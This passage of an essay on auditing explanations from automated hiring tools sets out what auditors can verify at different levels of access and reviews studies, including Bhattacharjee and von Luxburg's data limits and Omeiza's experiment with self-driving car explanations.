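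With many features, the regions can be tiny. Suppose there are 20 unrelated features and a rule covers only people who are in the same half of the population as Chloe on each. The rule would cover about one person in a million. A sample of 10,000 applicants would probably include nobody it covers except Chloe, so the auditor could not tell a correct rule from an invented one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditing can require an impractically large amount of data, and conclude that users of typical modern systems cannot audit their explanations by pooling them.

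The proof does not cover SHAP or other methods based on Shapley values, because their explanations do not specify a region in which they hold. Passing the test also would not make an explanation trustworthy, because a rule can match the system's decisions and still mislead in some other way. Still, the result rules out the simplest kind of audit, in which the employer sends a file of decisions and explanations for the auditor to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest using a third-party auditor with more access to the model, and perhaps to its training data.

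Each additional level of access closes off some ways of misleading the auditor.

| What the auditor has | What she can check | How the employer could still mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that the employer selected | Whether the stated facts match the applications | By choosing convenient pairs and reasons |
| Decisions and explanations for a random sample | Selection rates, and obvious contradictions | By inventing explanations that too few similar cases can contradict |
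| The ability to submit her own records | Whether changing one feature changes the score | By recognising her records, or answering from a different model |
| The model, the full lists and the logged scores | Whether reruns match the log, and contributions by her own method | By having used a different model and falsified the log |
| The training data and later results as well | Whether a feature predicts performance, and what a model without it would do | By recording results selectively |

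An auditor who can submit her own records avoids the obstacle in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof, because she no longer has to wait for someone like Chloe to apply. She can write a hundred versions of Chloe's application and see which ones the tool accepts. The employer could still give her a compliant model kept for inspections, but rerunning past decisions protects her against this. If the model she receives reproduces the scores that the employer logged on the day of each decision, it is very probably the one that produced them, as long as an outside party can confirm that nobody has changed the log.

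Employers and suppliers who want to protect a valuable model can require the auditor to keep it secret, as the GDPR already requires of data protection authorities.

### Explanations or outcome statistics

Bordt and colleagues argue for testing decisions directly, because an auditor with enough access to verify an explanation may no longer need it. With little access, she can check at most whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, but with more she can measure what the system does to different groups, which is what she wanted to know. Slack and colleagues report a similar argument by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, that explanations produced after a decision can never definitively prove or disprove that a model is unfair. The models Slack and colleagues built support this argument, because the explanations looked innocent while the decisions were completely discriminatory.

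Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, also cited in the review, argue that being able to interpret a model helps people judge whether it discriminates. The example of the invented employer supports their view, because its outcome statistics look balanced and only the contributions show that employment gaps count mainly against women. Statistics also need many cases and a record of who belongs to which group, so they are of little help to a single applicant who wants to know whether someone mistyped her mark, or to an auditor of a small firm that hires three people a year. But the review cites two further studies which found that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because permitted features can be correlated with forbidden ones.

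Some experimental evidence suggests that contrastive explanations help people decide who is at fault. In their 2021 conference paper *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues tested explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour. Winikoff, in his work on software agents, reports that contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did significantly improve how people assigned accountability for collisions and near misses.

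*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) gives a fuller account, which makes the result look both broader and less certain. In the study, 101 people in the United Kingdom viewed 24 traffic situations, each shown as a series of still pictures. Each group read one kind of caption: why the car acted as it did, why it did not do something else, what would happen if it acted differently, or simply what it was doing. Participants then answered 30 questions about situations without captions: ten on who had or had not broken a traffic rule, ten on what the car would do next, and ten on which description best fit the situation.

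People who had read "why not" captions averaged 20.2 correct answers, compared with 17.8 for "why", 16.1 for "what" and 15.5 for "what if". The difference in total score between "why not" and "why" was not significant. But on questions about broken rules, "why not" captions led to significantly better scores than every other kind, including "why" (p = 0.007). They also led to better scores than "why" captions on predicting the car's next action (p = 0.04) and in situations with emergency vehicles. The finding that understanding did not improve therefore applies only to the total score, and only to the comparison with "why". Participants still rated the "why" captions as better explanations, by 3.83 to 3.34 out of 5.

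The contrast may not fully explain the result. The researchers wrote the captions by hand from templates, and for near misses and collisions the "why not" template included an emphatic statement of the traffic rule, while the "why" template included only the offence that someone had committed. Since the study used unfamiliar road signs and had the cars drive on the right, readers of the "why not" captions may simply have learned the rules better. If so, an auditor might benefit just as much from seeing the selection criteria next to an ordinary explanation.

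The study also did not test explanations from a party with something to hide. In the near misses and collisions, another road user had broken the rules, and the template for collisions had the car explain why it was in the right, so participants who believed the car were correct. Explanations that help people assign blame could mislead an auditor if they blamed the wrong person, and the experiment does not show whether people would notice.

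This is a reason to start an audit with the decisions. The auditor can use selection rates, reruns and near-identical pairs to establish that a problem exists without relying on the employer's stated reasons. She can then calculate each feature's contribution herself to identify the feature responsible, and may also find problems that balanced totals conceal. The employer's explanation is useful mainly as a claim to test. If the employer says that references kept Chloe out, the auditor can improve the references in a copy of Chloe's application, run the model again, and see whether Chloe gets in.
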